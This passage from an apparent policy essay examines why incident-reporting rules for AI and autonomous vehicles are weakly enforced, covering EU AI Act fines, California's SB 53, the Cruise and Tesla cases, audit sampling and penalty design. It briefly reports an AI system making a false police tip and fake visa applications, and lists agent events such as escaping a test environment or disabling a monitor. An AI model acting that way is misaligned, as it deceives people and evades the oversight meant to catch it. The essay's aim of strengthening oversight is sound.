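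Article 99 lists the provisions that carry the 3% maximum fine. The list includes Article 26, which requires a hospital to report a serious incident to the provider and the authority, but not Article 73, which requires the provider to report. An authority might still penalize the provider indirectly, because the provider's quality management system must include a reporting procedure and each country can set its own penalties for other breaches. But the company that built the triage tool could dispute the size of its fine on grounds that the hospital would not have.

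Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine those that refuse. It can also test the models itself, with access to their source code if necessary. By early December it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but had announced no fine against a model provider and no order to restrict or withdraw a model. California had not announced a penalty under SB 53 either. Four months is too short to call the EU's powers a failure, since a fair investigation of a large company usually takes more than a year.

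The Commission has also drafted rules of procedure for cases involving the AI systems that the AI Office now supervises. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, broadly supports the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It supports the rules on access to the file, which let an accused company see the evidence against it, and on limitation periods, after which the Commission can no longer act. But it wants more protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and it wants the rules on time limits to treat everyone in a case equally.

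The criticism about third parties is the more important one. If a hospital sends the AI Office its nurses' complaints about a triage tool, the tool's maker may later read them in the file. The hospital may depend on the maker for support and updates, so it might prefer to say nothing. The maker needs to know the evidence to answer it, but doesn't always need to know who supplied it.

The European Union now lets small and mid-sized providers describe a high-risk system in a simplified form, which inspectors must accept. This meaningfully reduces the paperwork for a ten-person company, but it also leaves authorities with less to inspect and investigators with less to work from after an accident.

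### When the regulator knows only what the company reports

The Cruise case only partly supports the usual explanation for weak enforcement, which is that regulators depend on companies to report their own failures. Cruise misled the utilities commission, which had only a telephone call to go on, for 15 days. NHTSA also received a false report from Cruise, but it fared better because within a day it had a video of the dragging, which was evidence Cruise hadn't written.

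The explanation fits Tesla and frontier AI better. NHTSA learned of many Tesla crashes only when the company searched its own data. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police and its fake visa applications became known because Anthropic read its own transcripts.

Audits could reduce this dependence if auditors start from the developer's monitoring alarms and logs rather than its reports. Suppose a developer had 200 reportable events in a year and failed to report 20 of them. Checking the 180 reports would not reveal the omissions, but an auditor who picked 30 of the 200 events at random from the alarms and logs, and looked for a report of each, would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one. Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, will be much more useful if they work this way.

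Staff can reveal what an audit misses, including events that were never logged. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A support worker who reads the first customer complaint may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. European whistleblower law, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader and also protects contractors and former staff.

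### When the fine is too small

Another explanation is that companies can easily afford the penalties. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fines would be as follows.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 53 minutes |
| NHTSA, a related series of violations | $139 million | 5 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $300 million (3%) | 11 days |

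Suppose that reporting an incident honestly would cost this developer $5 million in lost customers and delayed work. A company that cared only about money would report it only if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the fine, came to more than $5 million. Under SB 53, it would hide the incident even if it was certain to be caught, because the fine would be only $1 million. Under the EU's maximum fine, a 1.7% chance of getting caught would be enough to make it report.

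SB 53's fine is therefore too low to work by itself. But Cruise's case suggests that larger fines would also have limited effect. The company gave regulators an incomplete account even though this put its permits at risk, and they were worth far more than any of these fines. Either it didn't expect regulators to find out or it didn't think carefully about the consequences, and a larger fine would do little in either case. Knight Capital also failed to build a working automatic block, even though it risked a ruinous loss.

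Whether a fine grows with delay can matter as much as its size. NHTSA's penalty rises every day, so a company that has missed the deadline still saves money by reporting sooner. SB 53 sets a maximum per violation and doesn't say that each day of delay is a new violation, so a developer that has missed the 15-day deadline may have little financial reason to report. California could correct this by adding a sentence that makes each day of delay a separate violation.

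Daily penalties that run from the date of each incident, however, would discourage companies from looking for old ones. Tesla sent in many of its late reports after going back through old data, and Anthropic found its old incidents by rereading transcripts. It would be better to start counting when the company finds the incident, or when a competent monitor would have found it, and to reduce the penalty for anything the company reports promptly after its own search. Authorities that set a fine under the EU's AI Act must already consider whether the company reported the breach itself. American prosecutors likewise gave Cruise credit for cooperating, although it did so only after learning that they were investigating. Prompt reporting shouldn't reduce an injured patient's claim against the triage company.

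### When the definition lets the company off

Vague definitions don't explain either of the car cases. A robotaxi dragging a pedestrian is plainly reportable, and the form required a description of the events after the crash. Tesla's deadlines were also clear, apart from the dispute over notice.

Frontier AI is different because SB 53's definition is too narrow and the White House demand is too vague. NHTSA's order avoids both problems by listing observable events, such as an opened airbag or a trip to hospital, that a company can check without judging how dangerous its product is. For AI agents, the events that Gomez and colleagues want companies always to report could also include unauthorised access to an outside computer, an escape from a test environment and a disabled monitor. Borrowing NHTSA's definition of notice would also help, so that an unverified complaint is enough to start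 the reporting period.

### When there are too few people

A shortage of staff is the hardest explanation to test, because agencies seldom say which cases they dropped. At an hour per report, fewer than six people could read all 9,574 of NHTSA's reports in a year, but investigations take far more work. In its letter to Tesla, the agency asked for a separate explanation of each late report, and its staff have to compare the answers with the company's data.

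Frontier models generate few reports, but expertise is scarce, and regulators want to hire the same people as developers do. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, but another has joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal and don't discredit the report, but they show that a state office has to outbid AI developers when it hires. The licensed auditors that California's experts recommend would ease the shortage, provided that the state, not the developer, chooses them.

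Sharing evidence costs regulators much less than hiring staff. Nine days after the crash, staff from California's utilities commission happened to meet DMV staff and learned that a longer Cruise video existed. A frontier developer may soon have to report the same incident to offices in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. If those offices compared the reports, a developer that left something out of one would have to leave it out of all of them to avoid detection.
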